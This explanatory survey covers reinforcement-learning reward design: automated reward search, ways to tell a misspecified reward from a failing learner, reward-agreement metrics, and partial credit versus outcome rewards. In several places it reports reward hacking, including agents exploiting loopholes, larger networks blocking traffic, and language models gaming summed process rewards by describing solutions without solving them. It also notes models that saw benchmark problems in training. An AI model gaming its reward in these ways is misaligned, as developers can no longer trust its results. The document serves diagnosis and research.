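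Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks, including three gaits for a robot dog and a sideways crawl for the Ant robot. A video model rated the resulting behaviour 4.14 out of 5 on average. The best of five other systems that use language models scored 3.56, and Eureka averaged 3.16. Human judges favoured ROOT less clearly, preferring it in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons. On measurements taken from the simulator, such as whether the feet touched the ground in the right order, ROOT came first on three of the seven tasks. On the sideways crawl, it scored 48 percent, while Text2Reward, an older system, scored 65 percent.

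The experiments did not include a sparse or hand-designed reward, so they give no evidence on whether ROOT does better than people. They do show that a search can make progress without a formula for success. But the video model's judgement replaces the fitness function, so any consistent error in that judgement would mislead the search.

### The cost of a search, and the replies to other objections

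Writing rewards with a language model is usually the cheap part of the search. Gao and colleagues report that writing 80 rewards for the Ant robot cost about 32 cents with RF-Agent and 18 cents with Eureka. Training policies on the rewards took far longer than writing them. On a machine with four graphics cards, a search of 80 candidates took about nine hours per Isaac Gym task, and a search of 512 took about 40 hours per two-handed task. Ma and colleagues report that each Eureka search took less than a day on eight data-centre graphics processors, but they ran five searches for every task.

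Better search methods still require many training runs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent doesn't reduce the number. The Reward Design Agent trains 20 policies per tabletop task and 40 per humanoid task. Lee and colleagues found that it needs a reasonable number of candidates, and in one test, raising the number per round from one to eight increased success from 20 to 100 percent.

Advocates reply that computing time is cheaper than experts' time, and that people who design rewards by hand must also train a policy to test each idea. Policies for different candidate rewards can also train in parallel overnight. This is convincing when a fast simulator exists. Each two-handed policy trains for 100 million steps. At 50 steps per second, a physical robot would need about 23 days to do that, and 32 years to test 512 rewards one after another.

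The simulator must also expose the quantities that the reward uses, such as the exact position of every fingertip. A robot with only a camera would have to estimate them. Advocates answer that only training needs these quantities, since the finished policy can run elsewhere. Sadikoglu and colleagues, for example, trained a trotting policy in simulation and ran it on a physical robot dog.

Another objection is that the language model may be recalling published rewards instead of designing new ones. Ma and colleagues point out that both of their benchmarks appeared around or after the time GPT-4's training data ended. They also found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the hand-designed ones. Newer models may have seen the benchmarks, so Gao and colleagues invented two tasks for the Ant robot, lying on its back and running to a checkpoint and returning. RF-Agent's rewards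 produced success rates of 73 and 82 percent, compared with 12 and 5 percent for training on success alone. Neither task had a hand-designed reward, but these results make simple recall an unlikely explanation.

A generated reward also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and the search deliberately tunes it to one learner. Advocates reply that they test every reward by training a policy on it, and that they can repeat the search if the learner changes. That test covers only the amount of training used in the search. Liu and colleagues trained candidates for 3,000 epochs and final policies for 20,000. When they removed parts of MLREF, the search often chose rewards that did well in the short runs but poorly in the long ones. With the full system, the reward that scored highest in the short runs also did best in the long ones, but they checked this on only three tasks.

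## Is the reward wrong, or is the agent failing to learn?

Each remedy described so far depends on a correct diagnosis. Better exploration won't fix a reward that is maximized by circling in a lagoon, and rewriting a correct reward because an agent is stuck may introduce a fault. Designers often guess whether the reward or the algorithm is the problem. When progress stalled, the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had changed the reward about as often as the algorithm.

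Most of those practitioners judged a reward by watching the agent it produced. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that it can mislead. An agent may behave badly because training failed, even though the reward is right, or behave well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, so the error doesn't show. If a change in the environment then makes A unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

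### Scoring a good attempt under the same reward

Andrew Ng, one of the three people who proved the theorem on potential-based shaping, teaches a test that can often separate the two faults without any further training. Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, takes the example of a helicopter whose learned controller flies much worse than a human pilot. The fault could lie in the simulator, the learning algorithm or the reward, and he checks them in this order:

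1. Fly the controller in the simulator. If it flies well there but badly on the real helicopter, the simulator is inaccurate.
2. Otherwise, score the pilot's flight and the controller's flight with the same reward.
3. If the pilot's flight scores higher, the learning algorithm is at fault, because the reward ranks the two flights correctly and the algorithm still settled on the worse one.
4. If the controller's flight scores as high or higher, the reward is at fault, because it fails to put the better flight first.

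Ng (2022) calls this the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. He adds that the reference doesn't have to be the best possible behaviour, only better than what the algorithm produced.

In DoorKey, a good attempt that uses half of the allowed steps earns 0.55, and an agent that never reaches the green square earns 0. The better behavior earns more, so the problem is that the agent is failing to learn. With a bonus of 0.1 for each door opening, the good attempt earns 0.65, but an agent that opens the door ten times without reaching the green square earns 1.0. The worse behavior now earns more, so the reward is wrong. The plain bonus in the small task with states A and B has the same flaw, as does the score in CoastRunners, where the circling boat outscored human players.

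The reward may still be wrong even if the good attempt earns a higher return than the agent. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.2 for entering B, walking straight to the dock returns 1.01, while a half-trained robot that pushes against the wall returns 0, so the test points to the learner. The designer improves the learner, which then finds that shuttling between A and B returns 1.05, and the same test now points to the reward. The reward was wrong from the start, but the first agent was too weak to exploit it. Ng says only that a higher return for the good attempt suggests that work on the learning algorithm is worthwhile.

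A bad policy's higher score can also mislead if the reference policy is mediocre. In the earlier spacecraft example, with a crash penalty of 300, trying to land and crashing half the time scored −300, while hovering until time ran out scored −400. A designer who thinks hovering is better than wrecking half the craft might use hovering as the reference and conclude that the reward is wrong. But landing every time scores −100, the highest of all, so a better learner would have done what the designer wanted. A recorded safe landing would have been a better reference. If the reference is the best achievable policy and a worse one outscores it, the reward is misspecified in the formal sense, unless another equally good policy outscores both.

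Ng's rule also treats a tie as evidence against the reward, which can mislead when rewards are sparse. In DoorKey, an agent that picks up the key but runs out of time scores 0, and so does one that turns on the spot. Using the first as the reference for the second would suggest that the reward is wrong, even though it describes the task correctly. With a sparse reward, the reference has to be a successful attempt.

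When a system fails on many different inputs, Ng recommends running the test on each failure and counting the results. If the scoring function caused 95 percent of the failures, even a perfect search algorithm could remove only about 5 percent of them. A developer could run the same test on math problems that a language model failed by giving the verifier a correct solution to each.

### Eight checks that need no trained agent

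In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Bradley Knox and colleagues evaluate a reward separately from any learning algorithm. They reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents and studied the rewards in ten of them closely, often by writing to the researchers.

| Check | What it looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive rather than for the outcome, with no guarantee | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
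| Order of preference | Pairs of trips that the reward ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | The other 2 rewards tolerated far too many crashes |
| Learnable loopholes | Unwanted habits in the trained agent that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, but one racing agent clung to the centre of the track |
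| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | Example: passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial and error | Changes made to suit one learner | All 8 teams that described their process had worked this way |
| Incomplete description | No record of the discount factor, time limit or other settings | 9 of 10 publications left something out |

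Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a problem, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

One of the seven rewards that failed the second check came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501, while a parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues had to assume details such as the length of the route, and they added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the researchers had trained with discounting. Another of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash does no harm. Even so, small changes in the assumptions would not close the gap between 501 and 0 in the CARLA example.

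Ranking a crash below a parked car isn't enough to make a reward safe, because the reward also sets how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a car crashes on a share c of its trips. Driving and staying parked score the same when

(1 − c) × G_success + c × G_crash = G_parked,

where G is the return of each kind of trip. Solving for c gives

c = (G_success − G_parked) / (G_success − G_crash).

One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing a road junction. It pays 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of a fifth of a second. A crossing that takes four seconds earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second limit earns −1, and a crash halfway across earns −10.1. The indifference point is therefore

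c = (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.165.

Under this reward, driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the threshold is about one collision every 110 metres. The other reward had a stricter threshold of about one collision per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

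For driving and waiting to have the same expected reward at one crash in 10,000 crossings, the collision penalty at the junction would have to rise from 10 to about 18,000. A beginner that crashes once in a hundred crossings would then average about −179 by driving and −1 by waiting, so it would learn to wait. Designers usually defend lenient penalties for this reason, and the spacecraft that learned to hover had the same difficulty. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the strict penalty in the true reward and treating the leniency as temporary shaping, with a collision penalty that starts small and grows to its full value as the agent improves. Starting from a good policy might also avoid the problem. With either method, the designer can still judge the finished agent against the true reward.

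The review also found that readers often couldn't apply Ng's test to the published results. Of the ten publications it studied closely, eight used shaping, and only three of those eight reported the returns of their trained agents. Without the returns, readers can't tell whether a car crashed because the reward encouraged it or because the agent hadn't been trained well enough.

Knox and colleagues suggest a version of the reference test for loopholes that needs no expert demonstration. The designer takes an episode with the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scores both versions. If a DoorKey episode in which the agent opens the door ten times scores higher than a version in which it opens the door once and walks to the goal, the reward probably has a loophole.

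*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a person can't realistically work through all the ways a driving reward might encourage bad behaviour. It proposes software that generates dangerous traffic situations as a possible first step towards automatic checks. However, the two checks with the clearest results needed only three imagined trips and some arithmetic.

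### A score for agreement with a person's judgement

A designer who checks many pairs of episodes may want a single number to improve. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is the version of Kendall's tau that helped practitioners choose between Hungry-Thirsty rewards. A person says which episode in each pair is better, the designer calculates which one gets the higher return, and

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

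P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking used to compute the score if the episodes share the same distribution of starting states and never end. Computing TAC doesn't require knowing the true reward.

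The score does not separate a wrong reward from a silent one. Suppose a person ranks ten pairs of episodes and never declares a tie:

| Reward | Same order | Opposite order | Tied | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Sparse | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Sparse, with fewer successes in the sample | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.32 |

The dense reward contradicts the person's ranking on two pairs and the sparse reward on none, yet their scores are almost the same. The third row could show the same sparse reward scored on a sample with more failed episodes. When a reward never contradicts the person but ties some pairs, TAC is the square root of the share of pairs it ranks, so the score depends heavily on which episodes the designer collected. If the reward ties every pair, TAC is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

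The counts are therefore more useful for diagnosis than the score. Pairs that the reward and the person rank in opposite order are evidence against the reward. Ties suggest that the reward gives the learner little to learn from, and the remedy might be better exploration or an easier starting point. A tie can also be correct. If both episodes fail and the person prefers the one that came closer, the episodes differ in progress but not in success.

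Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the TAC score helps people write rewards. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for the landing task Lunar Lander. Each person saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's choices, and could see the return that their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the TAC score after every change. The researchers then trained five agents on each final reward. Agents landed on the pad in 63 percent of episodes with the TAC group's rewards and 20 percent with the other group's (p = 0.042). The TAC group also reported a workload about 30 percent lower, though they adjusted their weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

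The sample is very small, and the averages don't show how uneven the results were. For five people, a mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. The TAC group's figures are consistent with about four of six rewards working. If so, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18 percent of the time. The published test gives a lower figure, probably because it compares ranks and so also counts small differences between rewards that mostly failed. The result is encouraging, but one more working reward in the comparison group would have changed it noticeably.

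Since tuning by hand took so many attempts, Muslimani and colleagues also turned the score into a training objective. TAC itself jumps when a pair changes order, so a neural network can't learn from it by small steps. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

Here y is 1 if the person prefers the first episode and −1 if they prefer the second, G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and α sets how sharply the curve rises. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the loss for one pair, 1 minus this value, never exceeds 2, however badly the learned reward misjudges the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair whose returns differ by 10 in the wrong direction has a loss of about 10, so one mislabelled pair can change the learned reward a lot.

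As α grows without limit, errors in the labels provably don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, provided that each pair is more likely than not to get the right label. That condition fails for a judge who sees the tomato grid from the sprinkler square and consistently prefers the wrong episode. The proof also applies only in the limit, where training is impossible because the infinitely steep curve is flat everywhere except at the jump. In tests on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, rewards learned with Soft-TAC matched or outperformed those learned with the usual loss. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they captured different driving styles better.

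### Why measuring the distance between rewards needs a true reward

Another approach compares two rewards directly. Gleave and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which gives a distance of 0 to rewards that differ only by a positive scale or by potential-based shaping. The first step strips out any shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

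where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. If someone has added a potential that is high at s′, it raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount. A potential that is high at s lowers the first term and raises the third. The last term removes what remains. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two stripped rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

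Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by training perfectly on the wrong one of the two rewards. The limit is

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K is at least 1 and grows when the sample covers the agent's behaviour poorly. With gamma at 0.99, ‖R‖ and K at 1 and a distance of 0.1, the possible loss is 160. A policy that earned 1 on every step would have a return of only 100, so at that distance the guarantee is of little practical use. A large distance doesn't prove that a reward is bad either, since two very different rewards may lead to the same behaviour in a given environment.

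The main obstacle to using a reward distance is that a designer with a new task has one candidate reward and no true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another and trusting the largest group that agrees, since different methods are less likely to make the same mistake. But if all the labels came from people who missed the same fault, the rewards could agree and still be wrong.

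Sparse tasks are a partial exception, because a trusted measure of success can serve as the true reward. A designer could then measure how far a dense candidate reward is from it. But the harmless bonus of 0.15 in the corridor isn't potential-based, so a reward that includes it would differ from the true reward by this measure, even though walking to the dock is still the best policy.

The first step also causes a practical problem because it draws states independently, so the sample can include a jump from one end of the corridor to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that such transitions are absent from a learned reward's training data, so the values it gives them may be meaningless.

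### Checking the learner

If a good attempt outscores the trained agent while the agent's own results stay flat, the designer needs to know why the agent hasn't found anything like it. The simplest check is to count the agent's successes. If it has failed in all of 1,000 independent episodes, its success rate is very likely below 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of episodes). Without any successes, a sparse reward has given the agent nothing to learn from, so the agent's behaviour is no evidence about whether the reward is right.

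Plotting the task metric beside the return helps tell these problems apart. If both stay near zero, the agent probably isn't reaching any rewarded outcome. If the return rises while the task metric stays flat or falls, the agent is learning, but from the wrong signal. A designer who records only the return will mistake the second case for progress. Some automated systems turn these signs into warning rules, as discussed later with the tests of automated repair.

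When a language model trains with GRPO, the share of groups in which every answer is wrong can be used like a count of successes. Developers should record it separately from the share in which every answer is right, and for each problem, because an average can hide problems that the model almost never solves. If the problems with all-wrong groups keep changing, larger groups will include more successes. If the same problems fail every time, they may be too hard or their grader may be wrong.

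Repeating the training with different random seeds tests whether a failure was bad luck. If an agent finds the goal in 30 percent of runs, three runs will all fail about 34 percent of the time, and it takes nine runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. One success shows that the agent can sometimes learn from the reward, but the reward may still be wrong, so the designer still has to check what the successful agent does.

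Training for longer can also show which problem it is. On one set of Countdown puzzles, GRPO eventually caught up with the adaptive version of HPO, so stopping early would have made GRPO seem unable to learn when it was only slow. If the reward is wrong, however, more training tends to make the behaviour worse.

Two further experiments each change one thing while keeping the reward fixed. The first is to replace the learner. Nie and colleagues more than doubled accuracy by switching from group-relative to fixed scores, which showed that the reward hadn't been the problem. The second is to start the agent close to success, as in a reverse curriculum. If a DoorKey agent starts in the second room with the door open and soon learns to reach the green square, it probably has an exploration problem. If it turns back to play with the door, the reward is more likely to be the problem.

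### When a more capable agent changes the diagnosis

All of these checks are easier to run on small agents, but small agents may not reveal a flaw that appears in larger ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulations (motorway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). Their largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as their smallest. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

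In the traffic task that rewarded average speed, small networks learned to merge onto the motorway with only a slight delay to other cars, while larger ones learned to block the on-ramp. Anyone who had tested this reward only with a small network would have missed the flaw.

Four of the nine flawed rewards included the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm as networks grew. Another four measured the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of journey time, and three of these did harm. The ninth, which measured traffic on only some of the roads, also did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that what a reward measures is a bigger concern than its exact weights.

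Changes other than network size also exposed faults. One of the Riverraid rewards showed no fault when the network size changed, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. In a traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 episodes for each agent. It was usually strongly positive, even where the agent went on to exploit the reward, so it was of little use as a warning. It was also lower after training than near the start, so a designer who measures it only on early episodes will overestimate it.

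They also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much an agent's choices differed from those of a trusted smaller agent. The most common measure of such a detector is the chance that it rates a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent. One detector scored 89 percent on one task and 45 percent on another, and every detector they reported fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks.

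The experiments are weak evidence about the network sizes at which behaviour would change in modern systems, because one trusted traffic agent had a single layer of only four units. Whether the larger networks did worse at insulin dosing also depends on which reward is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues counted them as worse because they reduced the patient's risk but spent more money, while in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' version of the task, the flawed reward was the one that led to lower spending and worse health.

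Later work supports the general warning. The reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired for insulin dosing led to worse policies when training ran longer. Some rewards that Liu and colleagues selected by search in short runs also did poorly in long ones, although the cause may have been slow learning rather than loopholes. A probe run, which is a short training run to test a candidate reward, is therefore more reliable for rejecting rewards than for approving them. A team that moves to a larger network or a longer run should repeat the reference test, even if the reward is unchanged.

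### When the grader rejects correct answers

When a verifier assigns the reward, an agent can also fail because the verifier is wrong. Accepting wrong answers produces the familiar pattern of rising return and poor work. The error is harder to notice if the verifier rejects correct answers, because the training records look exactly like those of a task that is too difficult. Every answer in every group is marked wrong, and more samples, more seeds and longer training don't help.

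SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems in which a model has to change a program's code and automatic tests check whether the change works. Developers built it to measure coding ability, but such tests can also supply a training reward. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* both describe an audit of the benchmark that OpenAI published in February 2026. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

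OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. The audited sample doesn't represent the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked at the problems where flaws were most likely to turn up. Diagnosis depends on the repeatedly failed problems, though, and more than half of those in the sample had faulty graders. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass wasn't reliable evidence of skill either.

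Ng's test works here with one change. A developer can give the grader a known correct solution, and a rejection proves that the grader is wrong. An acceptance proves much less, because people usually write tests around one solution, and those tests may require details the problem never mentions, such as a particular function name. Submitting several correct solutions by different people is a better check. If the grader accepts only the solution its tests were written around, a model trained on it would be rewarded for guessing those unstated details.

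### From symptom to next test

A designer can run most of these checks before paying for another full training run. The cheapest come first in the right-hand column.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Return and task metric both stay near zero | The agent almost never succeeds | Score a known good attempt, count successes, then start the agent close to the goal |
| Return rises while the task metric stays flat or falls | The reward pays for something other than the task | Remove the unwanted behaviour from a recorded episode and compare the two returns |
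| A bad policy scores as high as a good attempt, or higher | A wrong reward, a tie between two failures or a mediocre reference | Repeat the comparison with the best successful attempt available |
| A good attempt scores higher, but the agent never finds it | A weak learner, possibly hiding a fault in the reward | Change only the learner, then repeat the comparison with the new agent |
| The agent parks, hovers or refuses to act | A penalty too heavy for its present skill, or a wrong reward | Calculate the failure rate at which acting and waiting score the same, and compare it with the agent's |
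| Many pairs of episodes in the opposite order to a person's ranking | A wrong reward, or a person who can't see what matters | Ask a second judge with better information about the disputed pairs |
| Many tied pairs but few in the opposite order | A sparse reward | Add successful episodes to the sample and count again |
| Some seeds succeed and others fail | Luck in exploration, or unstable training | Inspect a successful run for loopholes, then run more seeds |
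| The same problems come back all wrong in every group | Problems beyond the model, or a faulty grader | Give the grader several independent correct solutions |
| The agent works in simulation but not on the real machine | An inaccurate simulator | Replay the same actions in both and compare what happens |
| The task metric drops after a move to a larger network or longer training | A loophole that the earlier agent couldn't find | Score the earlier and later policies under the same reward |

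## Does partial credit buy speed at the price of correctness?

When the checks show that a reward is correct but the agent almost never earns it, the obvious fix is partial credit, which rewards attempts that get part of the way. Its defenders argue that even a correct reward is useless if it is too rare to learn from. Opponents reward only the outcome, because an agent may learn to collect partial scores without doing the task. Recent experiments offer some support for each side.

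### How a near miss can outrank a success

In a problem with four steps, for example, the true reward is 1 if all four are right and 0 otherwise, while partial credit gives 0.25 for each right step.

| Policy | True return | Partial-credit return |
|---|---|---|
| Always gets exactly three steps right | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gets all four right half the time, and none otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that moved from the second policy to the first would raise its partial credit but stop solving the problem. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, which makes them hackable in the sense used by Skalse and colleagues. Partial credit isn't misspecified here, though, because its best policy still gets all four steps right.

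Under their theorem on stochastic policies, two rewards avoid every such reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions.

The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that can flip a weighted coin at the start of an episode and remember the result. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. The agent uses the coin to choose between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Raising the chance of choosing the best policy from 0 to 100 percent raises the expected return from worst to best, so every other policy matches some setting of the coin under each reward. If a policy matched the 40 percent setting under one reward and the 60 percent setting under the other, a 50 percent coin would score higher than that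 policy under the first reward and lower under the second, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy therefore matches the same setting under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Partial credit distinguishes between failures that the outcome reward scores equally, so unlike potential-based shaping it can't leave the ranking alone.

Limiting the set of policies can remove the conflict. On a single four-step problem, a deterministic policy always gets the same number of steps right. Only a policy that gets all four right earns the true reward, and it also earns the most partial credit. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. With two problems, though, the conflict can return even among deterministic policies. A policy that solves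 one problem and gets every step of the other wrong averages 0.5 under both rewards, while a policy that gets three steps right on each averages 0.75 in partial credit and solves neither. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the theorem either.

However, the theorem counts even the smallest reversals. If a problem has n steps, each failure loses at least 1/n of the partial credit, so an average partial score of 1 − ε means that at most a fraction nε of attempts failed. With four steps, an average of 0.98 guarantees success on at least 92 percent of attempts. On a full-sized Sudoku, which has 81 cells, an agent could get one cell wrong every time and average almost 0.99 without ever solving a puzzle. A high partial score is therefore weaker evidence of success on longer tasks.

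Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Experiments are needed to determine whether partial credit does harm in practice.

### When exact answers earned nothing

In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), He, Lin and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about past conversations from a bank of stored notes. Their first reward gave 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, plus up to 0.2 for correct formatting. They had one graphics card, which limited them to four answers per question. The exact-match reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps, so the model could learn nothing from it about answering the questions through GRPO.

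They then switched to F1, a measure of word overlap:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

By step 5, the average reward was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.03, which gave GRPO differences to learn from.

Partial credit clearly restored a training signal, but there is little evidence that it improved the answers. The best of three trained models raised F1, the measure it was trained on, from 0.119 to 0.131 on one set of test questions and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and completeness, and gave that trained model slightly lower average grades than the untrained one (3.22 against 3.27, and 3.36 against 3.39). He and colleagues don't report the final models' exact-match accuracy or compare final models trained on the two rewards.

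The exact-match reward may have been wrong as well as sparse. For one test question, the reference answer was "Spotify", and a trained model replied with a 14-word sentence that correctly named Spotify. Exact matching would give that reply 0, and F1 gives it 0.13. F1 can also score a wrong answer above a right one. If the reference is "24 days", the answer "33 days" scores 0.5, while "You harvested it 24 days after you started watering" scores 0.36. A grader that checked for the right fact anywhere in the reply might have removed the need for partial credit. Sampling more answers per question might have helped too, since earlier work on a similar agent used exact matching with about 128 answers per question.

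### When right cells didn't add up to right grids

Partial credit did worse than an all-or-nothing reward in a Sudoku experiment. *AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve 4×4, 6×6 and 9×9 puzzles shown as images. After a short warm-up on 300 worked solutions, the model received a reward of 1 for a completely correct grid and 0 otherwise, plus a small formatting term. One variant replaced the all-or-nothing score with credit for partly correct grids. The table shows the share of test puzzles each model solved completely.

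| Training | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 49% | 7% | 2% | 20% |
| Partial credit, with adaptive curriculum | 59% | 13% | 0% | 24% |
| Whole grid only, no curriculum | 76% | 48% | 4% | 43% |
| Whole grid only, with adaptive curriculum | 89% | 65% | 22% | 59% |

A single wrong digit makes a Sudoku solution incorrect. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that partial credit reinforced grids that looked right locally but broke the rules of the whole puzzle. GRPO can amplify this problem. Suppose all eight grids in a group are wrong, seven with 60 percent of their cells right and one with 90 percent. The last grid gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct grid among seven wrong ones would get under the whole-grid reward. Scaling down the partial credit doesn't help in such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion.

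How the score counts cells may also matter. The puzzles leave about a quarter of their cells blank on average, so if partial credit covered every cell, a model could earn about 75 percent of the credit by copying the printed digits.

The researchers ran the partial-credit variant only once, but luck is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, because the overall scores of the two whole-grid methods varied by less than two points across three runs each. The zero on 9×9 puzzles is weaker evidence than it looks. The curriculum moves to harder puzzles only when the model does well on easier ones, so a model that solved 59 percent of the 4×4 grids may have had little or no practice on the largest ones.

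The shortfall on 4×4 grids is more convincing, but the model could already solve half of those after the warm-up, so it didn't need partial credit there. The experiment therefore shows that partial credit can do harm where the correct reward already works, but not what it does where that reward gives no signal.

### Easier puzzles instead of partial credit

The adaptive curriculum in *AdaC-GRPO* gets a signal from easier puzzles without paying for wrong grids:

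1. Sort the puzzles into 12 groups, with four levels of difficulty for each grid size, based on how much deduction a solver program needs.
2. Test the current model on a sample from the groups, counting only completely correct grids.
3. Among the groups where it succeeds between 30 and 80 percent of the time, train on the one with the highest success rate.
4. Test again and repeat. If no group is in that range, go back to the previous group, or stop if the model succeeds more than 80 percent of the time on all of them.

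The range surrounds the 50 percent success rate at which GRPO's signal is strongest. Li, Liu and colleagues measured the effect by giving the 9×9 training puzzles to two versions of the model. A group of eight answers gave no signal about solving the puzzle if all eight were right or all eight were wrong. This happened in 99.7 percent of groups from the version that had only done the warm-up and 54.7 percent of groups from the version that had worked up through the smaller grids.

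The steps in difficulty between groups had to be small. When the researchers grouped puzzles only by grid size, success on 9×9 puzzles fell from 22 to 1 percent. Even the full method solved 7 and 2 percent of puzzles at the two hardest levels. On a set of logic puzzles and a set of mathematics problems, it beat plain GRPO by only 1 to 1.5 points. The method also requires tasks that can be sorted by difficulty, which may be hard for open-ended work.

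### Scoring each step of an argument

The same dispute arises when developers train language models to reason. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. The step scores usually come from a process reward model, a neural network trained for this task. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known training dataset for these models, with about 800,000 human labels on solutions to 12,000 problems.

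Early work mostly used these judges to choose among finished answers, which they do well. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested its judge on competition-style problems, using 1,024 answers per problem that another team had generated with a language model. The answer the judge scored highest was right 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for the most common answer. Training is a harder test, because it changes the model to produce whatever the judge scores highly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it described its R1 reasoning model in 2025.

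Cheng and colleagues blame the usual practice of adding up the step scores. Suppose a flawed solution's steps score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.8, and a sound solution's two steps score 0.3 each. The flawed solution gets the higher total, 0.7 to 0.6, although one of its steps is badly wrong. In their experiments, adding up the scores made training collapse almost at once. The model could score well by describing how it would approach a problem without ever solving it.

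They therefore valued a solution by its worst step, which gives −0.8 and 0.3 in the example. Training then did about as well as with an outcome reward and took 30 percent as many steps. Their best model also used a small amount of outcome reward.

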